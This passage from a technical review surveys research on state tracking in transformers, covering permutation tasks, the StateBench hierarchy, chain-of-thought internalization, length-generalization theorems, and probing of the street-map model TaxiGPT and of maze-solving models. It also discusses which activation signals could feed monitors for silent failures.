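### Shortcuts that keep part of the state

A model can also lose the exact state while retaining some true fact about it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* shows how this happens in models that track the order of three or five objects through a series of rearrangements. The models, mostly the 160-million-parameter version of the language model Pythia, were trained on sequences of 100 rearrangements to give the order after each one. Each model learned one of two methods.

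The first is the *associative* method. It relies on the fact that rearrangements can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in sequence: doing the first two and then the next two has the same effect as doing all four one by one. Take eight rearrangements, numbered 0 to 7, and follow what the last position holds:

1. At the start, it holds only rearrangement 7.
2. After one layer, it holds the combined effect of 6 and 7.
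3. After two layers, it holds the combined effect of 4 to 7.
4. Meanwhile, position 3 has combined 0 to 3 in the same way. The third layer joins the two results, so the last position now holds the combined effect of all eight.

Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements that a position covers, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements. No layer holds a running state that it updates after each rearrangement.

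In the second method, called *parity-associative*, the model first finds the *parity* of the final order, meaning whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it. It only needs to check whether the number of rearrangements that each amount to an odd number of swaps is even or odd. It does this in its early layers, where some attention heads attend almost exclusively to these rearrangements. Parity rules out half of the possible orders. The model then finds the right order among the rest by combining stretches, much as in the associative method.

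To check that the models compute this way, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations for the earliest positions at a chosen layer. If this brought back the original answer, those positions still held information needed for the answer. In both kinds of model, the number of early positions that no longer mattered grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if each layer doubles the distance that information has travelled.

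Associative and parity-associative models both stayed accurate up to a length close to that of the training data, then dropped steeply. In associative models, accuracy fell below 98% at the same length for the exact order and for its parity. In parity-associative models, accuracy on parity stayed above that threshold for longer sequences than accuracy on the exact order did. Associative models also tended to stay accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models.

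Between those two lengths, a parity probe could miss trouble that a probe for the exact order would have shown. The same split appears between layers within the training length. In the early-to-middle layers of parity-associative models, a probe already reads parity almost perfectly, but the exact order is not yet there to read. The probes covered only sequences of up to 100 rearrangements, so the evidence beyond that length comes from the models' outputs. The activations must still carry parity at those longer lengths, because the outputs depend on them, but a probe fitted to short sequences might not read it.

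A program can also check parity without a probe, by computing the parity of the input and comparing it with the parity of the model's answer. How useful this is depends on the method the model learned. Suppose a model has lost track of three objects and picks at random among their six possible orders. Three of the five wrong orders have the wrong parity, so the check catches 60% of the wrong answers. If the model still tracks parity correctly and picks at random among the three orders with that parity, the check catches none.

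In some associative models, a linear probe cannot read parity at any layer, even though the models answer correctly. A monitor that relies on such a probe could therefore also make the reverse mistake and would raise false alarms on these models.

A tester can't tell from the architecture which method a model has learned. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two, and runs that learned different methods sometimes differed only in the order of their training data. Pythia models mostly learned the associative method if they had first trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative method if they had not. Plotting accuracy on the exact order and on parity against sequence length shows most clearly which method a model uses. The difference shows up early. In an experiment that lengthened the training sequences in stages, associative models trained on 25 rearrangements already handled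 50, and parity-associative models did not.

### Tasks that strain the architecture

Some kinds of state are harder to track than others, whatever the length of the input. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts them into four levels and introduces a test set, StateBench, that covers all four. Each problem gives starting values for 2 to 16 variables and a long list of updates, then asks for the final values.

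At the first level, *r-trivial*, a variable never changes once it has a value. At the second, *aperiodic*, a new value can overwrite an old one, but only the last write matters. Formally, for every update *x* there is some *n* with *xⁿ* = *xⁿ⁺¹*, so after enough repeats, another repeat changes nothing. Setting a variable to 4 meets this condition, but adding 5 on a clock face does not, because the hand keeps going round. Updates like this, which depend on a variable's own old value, make up the third level, *soluble*. The fourth, *general finite*, includes swaps between variables. Tracking any order of three objects is still soluble, but tracking any order of five is not, so the five-ball puzzle belongs to the fourth and hardest level.

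StateBench derives all four versions of a problem from the same source and keeps the number of variables and the positions of the updates fixed, to vary one thing at a time. The study trained 275-million-parameter models on problems with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on problems with up to 64,000.

Some of the models were transformers, and others used Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that reads the input in order and stores information in a matrix of fixed size. At each step, it erases a share β of what the matrix holds under some key and writes a new value there. β ranges from 0 to 1 in one version and from 0 to 2 in the other. A β above 1 reverses the sign of the old content, and two reversals at β = 2 restore the original, which makes it easier to represent states that alternate.

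| Level | Example of an update | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | let x = 4 | Learned it, but failed on longer inputs | Accurate up to 64,000 updates |
| Aperiodic | x = 4, later x = 2 | Learned it, but failed on longer inputs | Accurate up to 64,000 updates |
| Soluble | x = x + 5 | Failed on longer inputs | Accurate up to 64,000 updates |
| General finite | swap x and y | Did not fully learn even the training lengths | Learned the training lengths; failed on longer inputs |

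How soon a model failed depended on its design. Transformers with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent each token's position, lasted to about ten times the training length, while those without any position encoding got worse as soon as inputs exceeded the training length. On the hardest level, the Gated DeltaNet models with β up to 2 also lasted to about ten times the training length, and the others got worse immediately. Hybrids of the two designs behaved much like their recurrent parts.

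These results partly conflict with what theory might suggest. Even a transformer with limited numerical precision can provably represent every r-trivial problem at any length, yet the trained transformers failed on long r-trivial inputs. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Conversely, earlier theory suggested that Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1 could not follow alternating states, but the model solved the soluble problems, possibly because, as the study proves, rounding in low-precision arithmetic can make the stored values alternate.

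Models trained on general text did worse than those trained directly on the task. Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, was tested along with a hybrid version of it. Both did well on r-trivial problems, reached about 90% accuracy on aperiodic ones before dropping on longer inputs, and were at chance on general finite problems of every length. These are their best results across six wordings of the same problem. Wording mattered a great deal. Small models were nearly perfect on some r-trivial problems written as hidden "magic numbers" in a passage of text, but near chance when the same problems described spreadsheet cells.

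The study also tested four proprietary models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. They had to write out the final values themselves. All did well on the two easier levels, but their accuracy on the two harder ones fell to chance by the time inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

StateBench records only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether these failures were silent. But some warning signs are in the input itself. A program can count the updates and check whether they include increments or swaps. *Sensitivity*, the share of steps at which a changed value could alter the final result, had a median of 0.08 on the two easier levels and about 0.75 on the two harder ones. Even within the hardest level, the trained models did worse on problems with higher sensitivity.

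If a problem contains only fixed values and swaps, every final value must have appeared in the input, so an answer with any other value is wrong. This check does not work on soluble problems, because increments create new values.

### Steps written out and steps absorbed

State tracking is easier when a model writes out every intermediate state before it gives the final one. Because this makes answers long and slow, researchers have also tried to train models to do the same steps internally. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, compared the two methods on counters that wrap around, where each state is the previous state plus a new number, modulo some *n*, and on a task with three objects to reorder.

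The four-layer transformers had to carry out 15, 20 or 25 steps. One group always wrote out every state. A second group began that way, but its training data gradually dropped the states, earliest first, until only the final one remained. A third group trained only on final answers from the start. Each set-up had 30 training runs, and a run counted as a success if its accuracy exceeded 95%. On ordinary test inputs, the first group succeeded, the second often did, and the third failed.

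On unusual inputs, the models that wrote out their steps did about as well as before, but those that had absorbed the steps succeeded far less often. In two runs that the researchers followed in detail, accuracy on unusual inputs fell gradually as the written steps were removed from training. So a model can become less reliable on unusual inputs while its ordinary test score stays high.

The unusual inputs contained more large numbers than the ordinary ones but were not longer. This can still act like a size shift inside the model. Over 25 steps of a counter modulo 5, the numbers in an ordinary input add up to about 50 on average, and those in an unusual one to about 80, more than four standard deviations higher. A model that writes out each state adds only two small numbers at a time, but a model that combines many numbers at once may have to handle totals that were very rare in training.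 Tsilivis and colleagues hypothesize something similar. They also proved that a simplified transformer can absorb the steps of a parity task and still be right on every input of the given length, but in that model the part that computes parity was fixed in advance. Absorbing the steps therefore need not cause the weakness, which may come from having to learn the arithmetic.

Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee success on longer inputs either. The transformer in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* wrote out its states but failed soon after its maximum training length of 20. At length 25, it got 8.8% of sequences right. It would have got nearly 99% if each step had kept the same chance of success, which suggests that the failure wasn't just a steady accumulation of small errors. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, made no errors even at length 30.

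The ranking reversed when the researchers changed the kind of input instead of its length. They trained both models on sequences that used only some of the possible moves and tested them on mixtures of all the moves. Only the transformer handled the mixtures perfectly.

When a model writes out each state, a program that knows the rules can check, one move at a time, whether each state follows from the one before. This is useful because the transformer relied almost entirely on the last state it had written. When the researchers replaced that state with a wrong one, the model gave the correct next state only 1.7% of the time, whereas errors in earlier states hardly mattered. After training on sequences that contained such errors, it recovered 89.6% of the time, and a probe could read the true previous state from its activations even though the written one was wrong. In a model trained this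 way, a mismatch between the written and decoded states would be a warning sign that a monitor could detect without knowing the right answer.

The same study reports a possible sign inside the network. Researchers could match about 90% of the MLP neurons in the transformer's last layer to the states they promote. On sequences that were too long, the share of active neurons that matched the correct state made what the study calls a "U-turn" in the last few steps. Computing that share requires knowing the correct state. A monitor could instead check whether the active neurons all promote the same state, but it would miss failures in which they all promote the same wrong one.

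### What the length-generalization theorems guarantee

Theorists have asked whether one can calculate in advance how long the training sequences must be for an idealised learner to work at any length. Their answers depend heavily on their assumptions.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, compare two transformers, one standing for the correct rule and the other for what a learner has found. They ask for a length *N* such that if the two nearly agree on every input of up to *N* tokens, they nearly agree on all inputs. For one-layer transformers, they prove that such a length exists and is at most of the order of

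max{ 2^(*p*/γ), *L*²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ² / ε² }

Here *p* is the number of bits of numerical precision, γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, and *L* measures the size of the weights. Δ is the interval after which position vectors repeat, |Σ| is the number of different tokens, τ is how far back the model can use exact relative positions, and ε is the permitted disagreement. Roughly, a larger vocabulary, more complicated use of positions or a smaller permitted disagreement requires longer training sequences.

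The proof replaces any long input with a short one on which each transformer gives almost the same output. A one-layer transformer's output depends mainly on the proportions of different tokens among those that receive attention, and a short input can closely reproduce these proportions. So if the two transformers agree on the short input, they must nearly agree on the long one.

This argument rules out dilution by assuming idealised transformers that multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, so the advantage of the highest score grows with the input. With *p* bits of precision and a gap of γ between the highest score and the next, the weights on lower-scoring items round to zero once the length reaches 2^(*p*/γ). At 8 bits, that happens at 256 tokens if the gap is 1, but only at 65,536 if the gap is 0.5. Ordinary transformers do not scale their scores this way,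 so the guarantee does not apply to them.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that for transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the model alone. They worked with C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts, and which matches the abilities of a certain idealised kind of transformer. The argument is by contradiction:

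1. Suppose an algorithm could calculate a length *N* such that any two different programs of a given size disagree on some string of at most *N* symbols.
2. We could then find out whether a program accepts any string at all, by comparing it with a program that accepts none on every string up to that length.
3. But a two-layer program can encode an equation in whole numbers, such as *x* · *y* = *z*, by accepting only strings in which the numbers of *x*s, *y*s and *z*s satisfy it.
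4. We could therefore decide whether any such equation has a solution, and mathematicians have already proved that no algorithm can do this in general.

This does not contradict the bound for one-layer transformers, which depends on more than size, including the gap between attention scores. Yang and colleagues also show that a sufficient length can be calculated for transformers that use fixed precision throughout, as real computers do. But this length grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case the learner needs a string that long.

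All these results concern a learner that sees and fits every input up to length *N*. With two symbols and a length of 100, that means more than 10³⁰ strings. Real training uses a tiny sample, and the model may learn a different rule that fits the sample equally well, as the parity-associative models show. A negative result still applies in these harder conditions, but a positive one doesn't.

A tester therefore has to find each model's breaking point by experiment, and a larger model does not necessarily break at a longer input. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers, but none could add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits could add 60-digit numbers.

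## Checking the internal map when a maze or street model goes wrong

A model that gives impossible directions may have learned a bad map, or it may have learned a good one and lost track of its position. The routes can look equally bad in both cases, but the difference matters for monitoring. If the map is good, a monitor may be able to detect from the activations when the model is about to confuse one place with another. A position decoded from the activations is much less useful if the map is bad. Two research groups examined the same street model and disagreed about which fault it has.

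### What the routes suggested

For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions such as N or SW, and an end token. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, shortest paths with random traffic delays, and random walks. Every training route had fewer than 100 directions.

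All three models did very well on the usual tests. Their most probable next direction was legal more than 99% of the time, meaning that a street left the intersection in that direction. A linear probe identified the current intersection correctly in 91% to 99% of cases.

A legal next move is weak evidence that a model has an internal map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills on one but not the other.

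The compression test uses longer continuations. It compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The tester samples 30 continuations after the first route and checks whether the model, after the second, gives every step in them a probability above 1%. A model that keeps track of its position and destination should pass, since the taxi's earlier route doesn't affect which continuations are valid. The random-walk model passed half of these tests, and the other two models passed 10% and 5%. When the test covered only one step, the random-walk model scored 100%.

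The distinction test checks the reverse, whether the model accepts different continuations in different situations. The random-walk model found all the sampled differences, and the other two models found 20% and 24%. These scores depend on the 1% cut-off. With a cut-off of one in a million, the random-walk model passed 99% of compression tests but found only 11% of the differences.

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by a model's routes, using routes the model generated between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. A program followed each route along real streets where it could. At the first illegal move, it added whichever street let the route continue longest. The random-walk model's map had streets pointing in physically impossible directions and crossing above other streets. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed a direction in 20% of them, to match the model's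 share of invalid routes. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just isolated mistakes in otherwise correct routes.

The detour test replaces some of the model's moves with other legal moves while it generates a route. When the test substituted the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability 75% of the time, the random-walk model completed 51% of routes correctly. The shortest-path model completed only 6% when the test intervened just 10% of the time.

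Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map, but their control does not rule out that the models had a good map and were wrong about their position. A driver with a perfect map who is mistaken about the current street will give a series of directions that fit a different location, and the reconstruction program would turn those into invented streets too.

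### Finding the map inside the model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in activation space. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was correct for 99.7% of 201,779 states from rides outside the training set. A trained linear probe reached 98.1%.

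In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about a feature, below interventions. Beckmann and colleagues therefore also intervened, with what they call a teleportation test:

1. The taxi is at intersection X, one move from its destination D.
2. Another intersection, T, is also one move from D, but in a different compass direction.
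3. At layer 11, the researchers subtract X's direction from the residual stream and add T's, each multiplied by 1.5.
4. The test succeeds if the model's most probable move is now the one that leads from T to D.

The edit succeeded in 93.0% of 200 trial scenes. The success rate was 0% without the edit and 8.0% with the directions of random intersections. Across all 24,877 suitable scenes, the average probability of the move from T to D rose from 10.0% to 56.9% with the edit.

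A model could represent every intersection without representing how streets connect them, so the researchers ran two more tests. In the first, they added an intersection's direction to the activations, fed the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%. In the second, they trained linear probes to predict from the activations where each legal move would lead, including moves the taxi didn't make. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. The exact set of legal moves can also be recovered from the intersection directions for 99.4% of intersections.

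Most of the map is therefore present, and the model uses its position on that map. Whether this counts as recovering the map depends partly on the definition. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by the sequences a model accepts, so a model that often gets its position wrong fails their definition no matter how good its stored map is.

TaxiGPT keeps a running position instead of recomputing it from the full list of moves. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, when the researchers erased position information from all earlier moves, the accuracy of the reading of the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the six most recent positions brought it back to 91.7%.

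A separate part of the activations encodes the compass bearing of the destination. Without it, only 23% of the longest trips reached their destination, down from 94%, but at least 99.5% of moves were still legal. A monitor that checks only legality would miss nearly all of this damage.

### Why one intersection gets confused with another

TaxiGPT stores its intersections in *superposition*, meaning it packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions. It has 4,516 intersection directions, but 90% of the variation among them lies in 244 of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions. At most 244 directions can be at right angles to each other in 244 dimensions, so most must overlap. The average angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other one is 48.1°.

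Because of this overlap, a reading for one intersection also picks up activity that belongs to others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) splits such a reading into two parts, which in simplified notation are

reading of *j* = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ), summed over all *i* other than *j*

Here *a* is the strength of a feature and **v** is its direction, a vector of length 1. The second part is called *interference*. For two directions 48.1° apart, **v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ is about 0.67. If the model stores the true intersection at a strength of 500, its nearest neighbour gets a reading of about 334, so the true one leads by 166. At a strength of 171, the lead is only 57, and a modest amount of stray activity can reverse it.

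On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, which keeps interference between them small. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that interference can also be useful, since features that often occur together can be arranged so that their overlap strengthens the signal.

TaxiGPT's arrangement of intersections also limits the harm. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups, each with a different set of legal moves, and averaged the directions that represent the intersections in each group. For 91.4% of intersections, the closest average was that of their own group. So when the model confuses two intersections, they often have the same legal moves, and its next move is legal anyway. They call this *affordance packing*. Anyone who checks only whether moves are legal will miss these mistakes.

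They measured two quantities at layer 18 to follow these confusions during a ride. The *position signal*, which they call the write, is the strength of the residual stream along the true intersection's direction. The *noise* is the typical size of the residual stream's readings along a fixed sample of 96 intersection directions.

### The rides that leave the map

Beckmann and colleagues call the random pairs of start and destination used to reconstruct the map a *stress test*. The pairs are a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in ordinary rides, so the test is a size shift. TaxiGPT reached the destination for 81% of pairs and made an illegal move in 8.5% of rides. The earlier study's figure of 20% invalid routes probably also includes rides that ended in the wrong place or ran out of moves.

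Across the stress test, the current intersection could still be decoded with 99% accuracy. But this figure is an average over whole rides, and a ride with sixty legal moves before one illegal move contributes mostly correct readings. In at least 53% of the illegal moves, the strongest reading was for the wrong intersection.

Failures were most common when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides meet both conditions. In the stress test, 5.4% of states met them, and these states accounted for 57.4% of illegal moves. An illegal move was therefore about 24 times as likely in these states as in the others.

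The position signal drops sharply in these states. It is also weaker at intersections whose directions overlap with many others and on routes to which the model assigns low probability. Changing only the destination token from a nearby goal to a distant one weakened the signal in 86.5% of cases. The noise grows with the number of moves.

Most confusions do no lasting harm. In these *recovering slips*, a wrong intersection briefly has the strongest reading, with a median position signal of 360. Its direction is close to that of the true intersection (median cosine 0.65), and it usually has the same legal moves. The earlier positions then help the model return to the correct position. TaxiGPT slipped in 1.52% of steps in the stress test and recovered within five moves 67.8% of the time.

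Beckmann and colleagues sorted the 1,681 illegal moves into four main kinds. The table's last column gives the share of the probability on illegal moves that disappeared when they removed the noise without changing the true position signal.

| Kind of failure | Share of illegal moves | Strongest intersection | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 24.7% | Wrong, but similar to the true one | 80% |
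| Silent slip | 23.9% | Correct | 90% |
| Full corruption | 28.7% | Wrong and dissimilar | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16.2% | Correct or wrong | 74% |

In a *fatal slip*, the median position signal falls to 244. The wrong intersection is less similar to the true one (median cosine 0.38) than in a recovering slip and shares only about a third of its legal moves, so a move that is legal at the wrong intersection is often illegal at the true one.

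In *full corruption*, the signal drops further, to 171, and the strongest intersection has almost nothing in common with the true one (0.08). Removing that intersection's activity eliminates just 34% of the illegal probability, because many others are also active. Restoring the position signal eliminates 75%.

*Give-up slips* come late in long rides, when a feature that promotes stopping becomes active far from the destination. The signal is stronger, at 296, but the noise is also higher, at 91 versus 56 in recovering slips. Suppressing the stopping feature barely changes the probability of an illegal move. Reducing overall excess activity lowers that probability by 15.2 percentage points more than random edits of the same size do.

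Another 6.0% of illegal moves were unlucky draws. The stress test samples each move from the model's probabilities, and in these cases the model had assigned illegal moves a total probability of less than 0.1%. The remaining 0.5% fit no category. The category boundaries are partly a matter of choice, such as the cosine of 0.2 that separates fatal slips from full corruption.

There is good causal evidence that the position signal affects the model's moves. When the researchers weakened the signal and added noise in states that the model had located correctly, the model began to make illegal moves. When they pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection that was already active, the model's top move became illegal in up to 48% of cases, and each of those moves was legal at the wrong intersection. A random push of the same strength made the top move illegal in 12% of cases.

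### When the top reading is correct

In silent slips, which make up 24% of the illegal moves, the true intersection still has the strongest reading. A probe that reports only its best guess therefore gives the correct intersection even as the model makes an illegal move, which is why these slips matter most for anyone relying on a probe.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the true intersection has a reading of 300 and three others have readings of 250 each. No street leads north from the true intersection, but one does from each of the others. A probe identifies the true intersection because it has the highest single reading. But the next layers receive all four readings, and the three from the wrong intersections can together raise the score for north above that of every legal move.

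The interventions support this account. Removing the noise eliminated 90% of the illegal probability in silent slips, more than in any other category. In 55% of cases, the illegal move was legal at the most active wrong intersection, compared with 32% for a random intersection. The remaining illegal moves presumably came from several wrong intersections combined, or from less active ones.

Judged only by the probe's top reading, a model can seem to represent its location correctly but not use it. Balogh and Jelasity drew a similar conclusion about the decoded board in most of their chess models. Silent slips suggest that these models may instead use the board but also be influenced by competing pieces that don't appear in the probe's best guess. Testing this would require the probe's full probabilities for each square and edits to the chess models' middle layers.

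A second monitor could catch the silent slips that the first one misses. It would look up which moves are legal at the decoded intersection and check whether the model's choice is among them. In a silent slip, the decoded intersection is correct but the chosen move is illegal there, so this check would always flag it. The monitor might not need a street map, since TaxiGPT's own intersection directions encode the legal moves almost perfectly.

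The same check can miss a fatal error, because the move may be legal at the wrong intersection. Comparing successive decoded positions would help in such cases. If the decoded position jumps between two intersections that no street connects, at least one of the readings is wrong.

Silent slips account for 9.0% of the illegal moves in a rerun of the detour test and 21.7% in the compression test. Full corruption is more common in the detour test, at 49.0%, so a top-reading probe would detect a larger share of the failures there.

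### What a stronger position signal repairs

If a weak signal causes the failures, strengthening it should prevent them. To check this, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move and repeated all three tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test: rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour test: rides that succeed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
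| Compression test: pairs that pass | 52.4% | 69.1% |

The repair prevented about two thirds of the failures in the stress test, but only about a third in the compression test and a quarter in the detour test. A weak position signal therefore explains the stress-test failures much better than the others. Some detour failures are of a different kind, since the model stopped in the wrong place in 10.7% of those rides. The repair is more useful for diagnosis than as a remedy, because whoever applies it must already know the taxi's true position.

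The reanalysis changes how to interpret the detour and compression scores. Individual forced moves disturbed the position signal no more than the model's own moves did. But the least probable legal move usually leads away from the destination, so forcing it repeatedly produces long, improbable rides that are still far from their goal. These are the conditions that weaken the signal in the stress test.

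In the compression test, the positions at the end of both routes decoded to the correct intersection in all 146 pairs that the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed, so wrong positions did not explain the failures. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the pass rate fell from 98.3% to 16.7%, although the decoded positions stayed correct in 99.8% of cases.

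The test also becomes much stricter as continuations get longer. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain about 2,550 steps, and a pair fails if the model gives any of them a probability of 1% or less. If these low-probability steps occurred independently, they would have to make up fewer than about one in 3,700 steps for the model to pass half the time. A low compression score shows that something goes wrong on long continuations, but not that the model failed to recognise the shared starting point.

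### What a missing map looks like

The two models trained on shortest paths are a useful contrast with TaxiGPT because they did about as well on the usual tests. The table's first two rows come from Vafa and colleagues, and the others come from Beckmann and colleagues. An intersection counts as reliably decoded if the averaging method decodes it correctly at least 90% of the time.

| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with delays | Random walks (TaxiGPT) |
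|---|---|---|---|
| Top next move is legal | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Linear probe reads the position | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Intersections reliably decoded | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Stress-test rides without an illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
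| Detour-test rides that succeed | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The three models look similar under the linear probe but differ clearly on the interventions and the street test. Part of the gap in the third row comes from the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe read the position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaging method. But editing along the probe's directions changed the next move as intended in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averaged directions, so the direction that is easiest to read is not always the one the model uses most.

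During training, a model can also learn which moves are legal before it has a usable map. In a smaller random-walk model, the exact set of legal moves was readable for 98.0% of intersections after 3,000 training steps, but only 21.8% of intersections could be reliably decoded. The share of intersections that could be reliably decoded was 99.6% by the end of training, at 300,000 steps.

A probe can also miss a map by looking for the wrong variable, such as "black" instead of "mine" in Othello-GPT. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes a transformer, trained on Sudoku solutions, that organises its information by row, column and box rather than by cell. A probe for individual cells could therefore wrongly suggest that the transformer has no representation of the board.

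### Mazes that outgrow the training inputs

A street model stores its map in its weights, but a maze model has to build a new map from each input. The input lists which neighbouring squares are connected and gives a start and a target, and the model writes out the path. The model can therefore fail while building the map, before it writes the first step.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained a model on mazes of up to 6×6 squares and found that linear probes could reconstruct most of a maze from the activations at a single token. On new 6×6 mazes, 99.2% of the model's paths reached the target and 84.0% avoided going through walls. On 7×7 mazes, 98.4% still reached the target, but only 29.7% avoided going through walls. A monitor that only checks whether the path ends at the target would raise almost no alarms.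 A program that compares each step with the maze's list of connections would catch every path through a wall without needing the activations or the solution.

The later study *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* looked more closely at larger inputs. Spies and colleagues trained models on densely connected 5×5 mazes and sparsely connected 6×6 ones, all placed in a 7×7 lattice so that every square's token was familiar. They compared a model called Stan, which learned a separate vector for each input position, with one called Terry, which used rotary position encoding. On mazes of familiar size, Stan solved 96.6% and Terry solved 94.3%. In a comparison of many models, only some of those with rotary encoding could solve mazes with more connections than they had seen in training.

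Each connection takes up four tokens: a square, a connecting arrow, another square and a semicolon. In both models, attention heads in the first layer gather the two squares at the semicolon by attending one and three tokens back. Spies and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break an activation vector down into a few active features, to find where this information ends up. In Terry, a single feature represents each connection. Stan combines a feature for the particular connection with a general one that is active at every semicolon. Spies and colleagues think earlier attempts to edit such models along a probe's direction failed because the edit would have altered both features at once.

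They then changed the map directly by switching a connection's feature on or off, and checked whether the model's path changed to suit the new maze. Switching a connection on generally worked better than switching one off. With Stan, every attempt to switch one off failed because the test needed a maze that included the extra connection, and Stan could not solve mazes with inputs that long.

When the researchers instead added the connection inside the model and left the input at its usual length, Stan behaved as intended in 35% of cases. So the later layers could, at least sometimes, use a map with more connections than the model could take in from its input. This suggests that one source of the failure is the first stage, where the model builds the map from a long list. It is unlikely to be the only source, since the other 65% of attempts failed.

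Stan's attention patterns also point to a possible problem with long inputs. Up to about position 100, the heads attend one and three tokens back, as they should. After that, they attend five and seven tokens back, to the squares of the previous connection, so a semicolon near the end of a long list may record the wrong connection.

The shift occurs near the point where the connection lists for the smaller training mazes end. A 5×5 maze without loops has 24 connections, which take up 96 tokens, while a full 7×7 maze has 48 connections and needs 192 tokens. Stan may have been trained on too few connections that late in the input. Unlike attention dilution, this fault sends strong attention to the wrong place, so a monitor that looks for weak attention could miss it. But Spies and colleagues did not test whether the shift causes wrong paths.

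Familiar tokens and a better position encoding may not be enough for a model to handle larger mazes. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) kept every maze on an 8×8 grid and varied only how many squares the maze covered. Models trained on one task, such as finding the shortest path, failed on mazes larger than those in training. Adding a related maze task with larger examples to the training helped models handle larger mazes on the first task too.

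### Signals that could feed an alarm

Beckmann et al. and Spies et al. used the true position or maze to look for the causes of failures. Neither group measured how many failures a monitor would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm, but several of their measurements could be adapted for use in a monitor.

In the street model, the position signal can't be measured in use, because that requires knowing the true intersection. A monitor could instead record the strongest intersection reading, its lead over the next strongest, and the overall noise. A small lead might indicate a silent slip that the top reading alone would miss. The monitor could also check for moves that are illegal at the decoded intersection, jumps between unconnected intersections, and activity in the stopping feature far from the destination. With an accurate street map, a program can catch illegal moves without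 this monitoring by following the route and checking each move.

A maze model's input contains the whole map, so a monitor could compare the connections listed there with those decoded at the semicolons, and raise an alarm before the model writes the first step of its path. This should be easiest in a model like Terry, where one feature corresponds to one connection. In a model like Stan, the monitor could also check whether the first-layer heads still attend to the connection just before each semicolon.

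A monitor that reads the model's activations or attention would have to outperform simpler rules that don't. In the street model, an alarm for rides that have passed 60 moves and are still at least 20 from their destination would cover 57.4% of the illegal moves in the stress test. In the maze model, counting input tokens may work as well as looking at attention.

A monitor that reacts to every slip would raise many false alarms. TaxiGPT slips on 1.52% of steps, so a ride of 60 moves contains 0.9 slips on average, but only 8.5% of rides include an illegal move. Even if it detected every slip without error, the monitor would raise roughly ten alarms for every illegal move and would still miss silent failures.

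## Testing whether output confidence falls away from the training data

Checking a model's output probabilities is much easier than reading its activations, but it gives a warning only if confidence falls when the model starts to fail. Two well-known results seem to disagree about whether confidence does fall. One is a proof that a common kind of network can become almost certain of its answers far from the training data. The other is a series of experiments in which unfamiliar inputs pushed predictions towards a constant, cautious output.

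### How a network becomes certain far from its data

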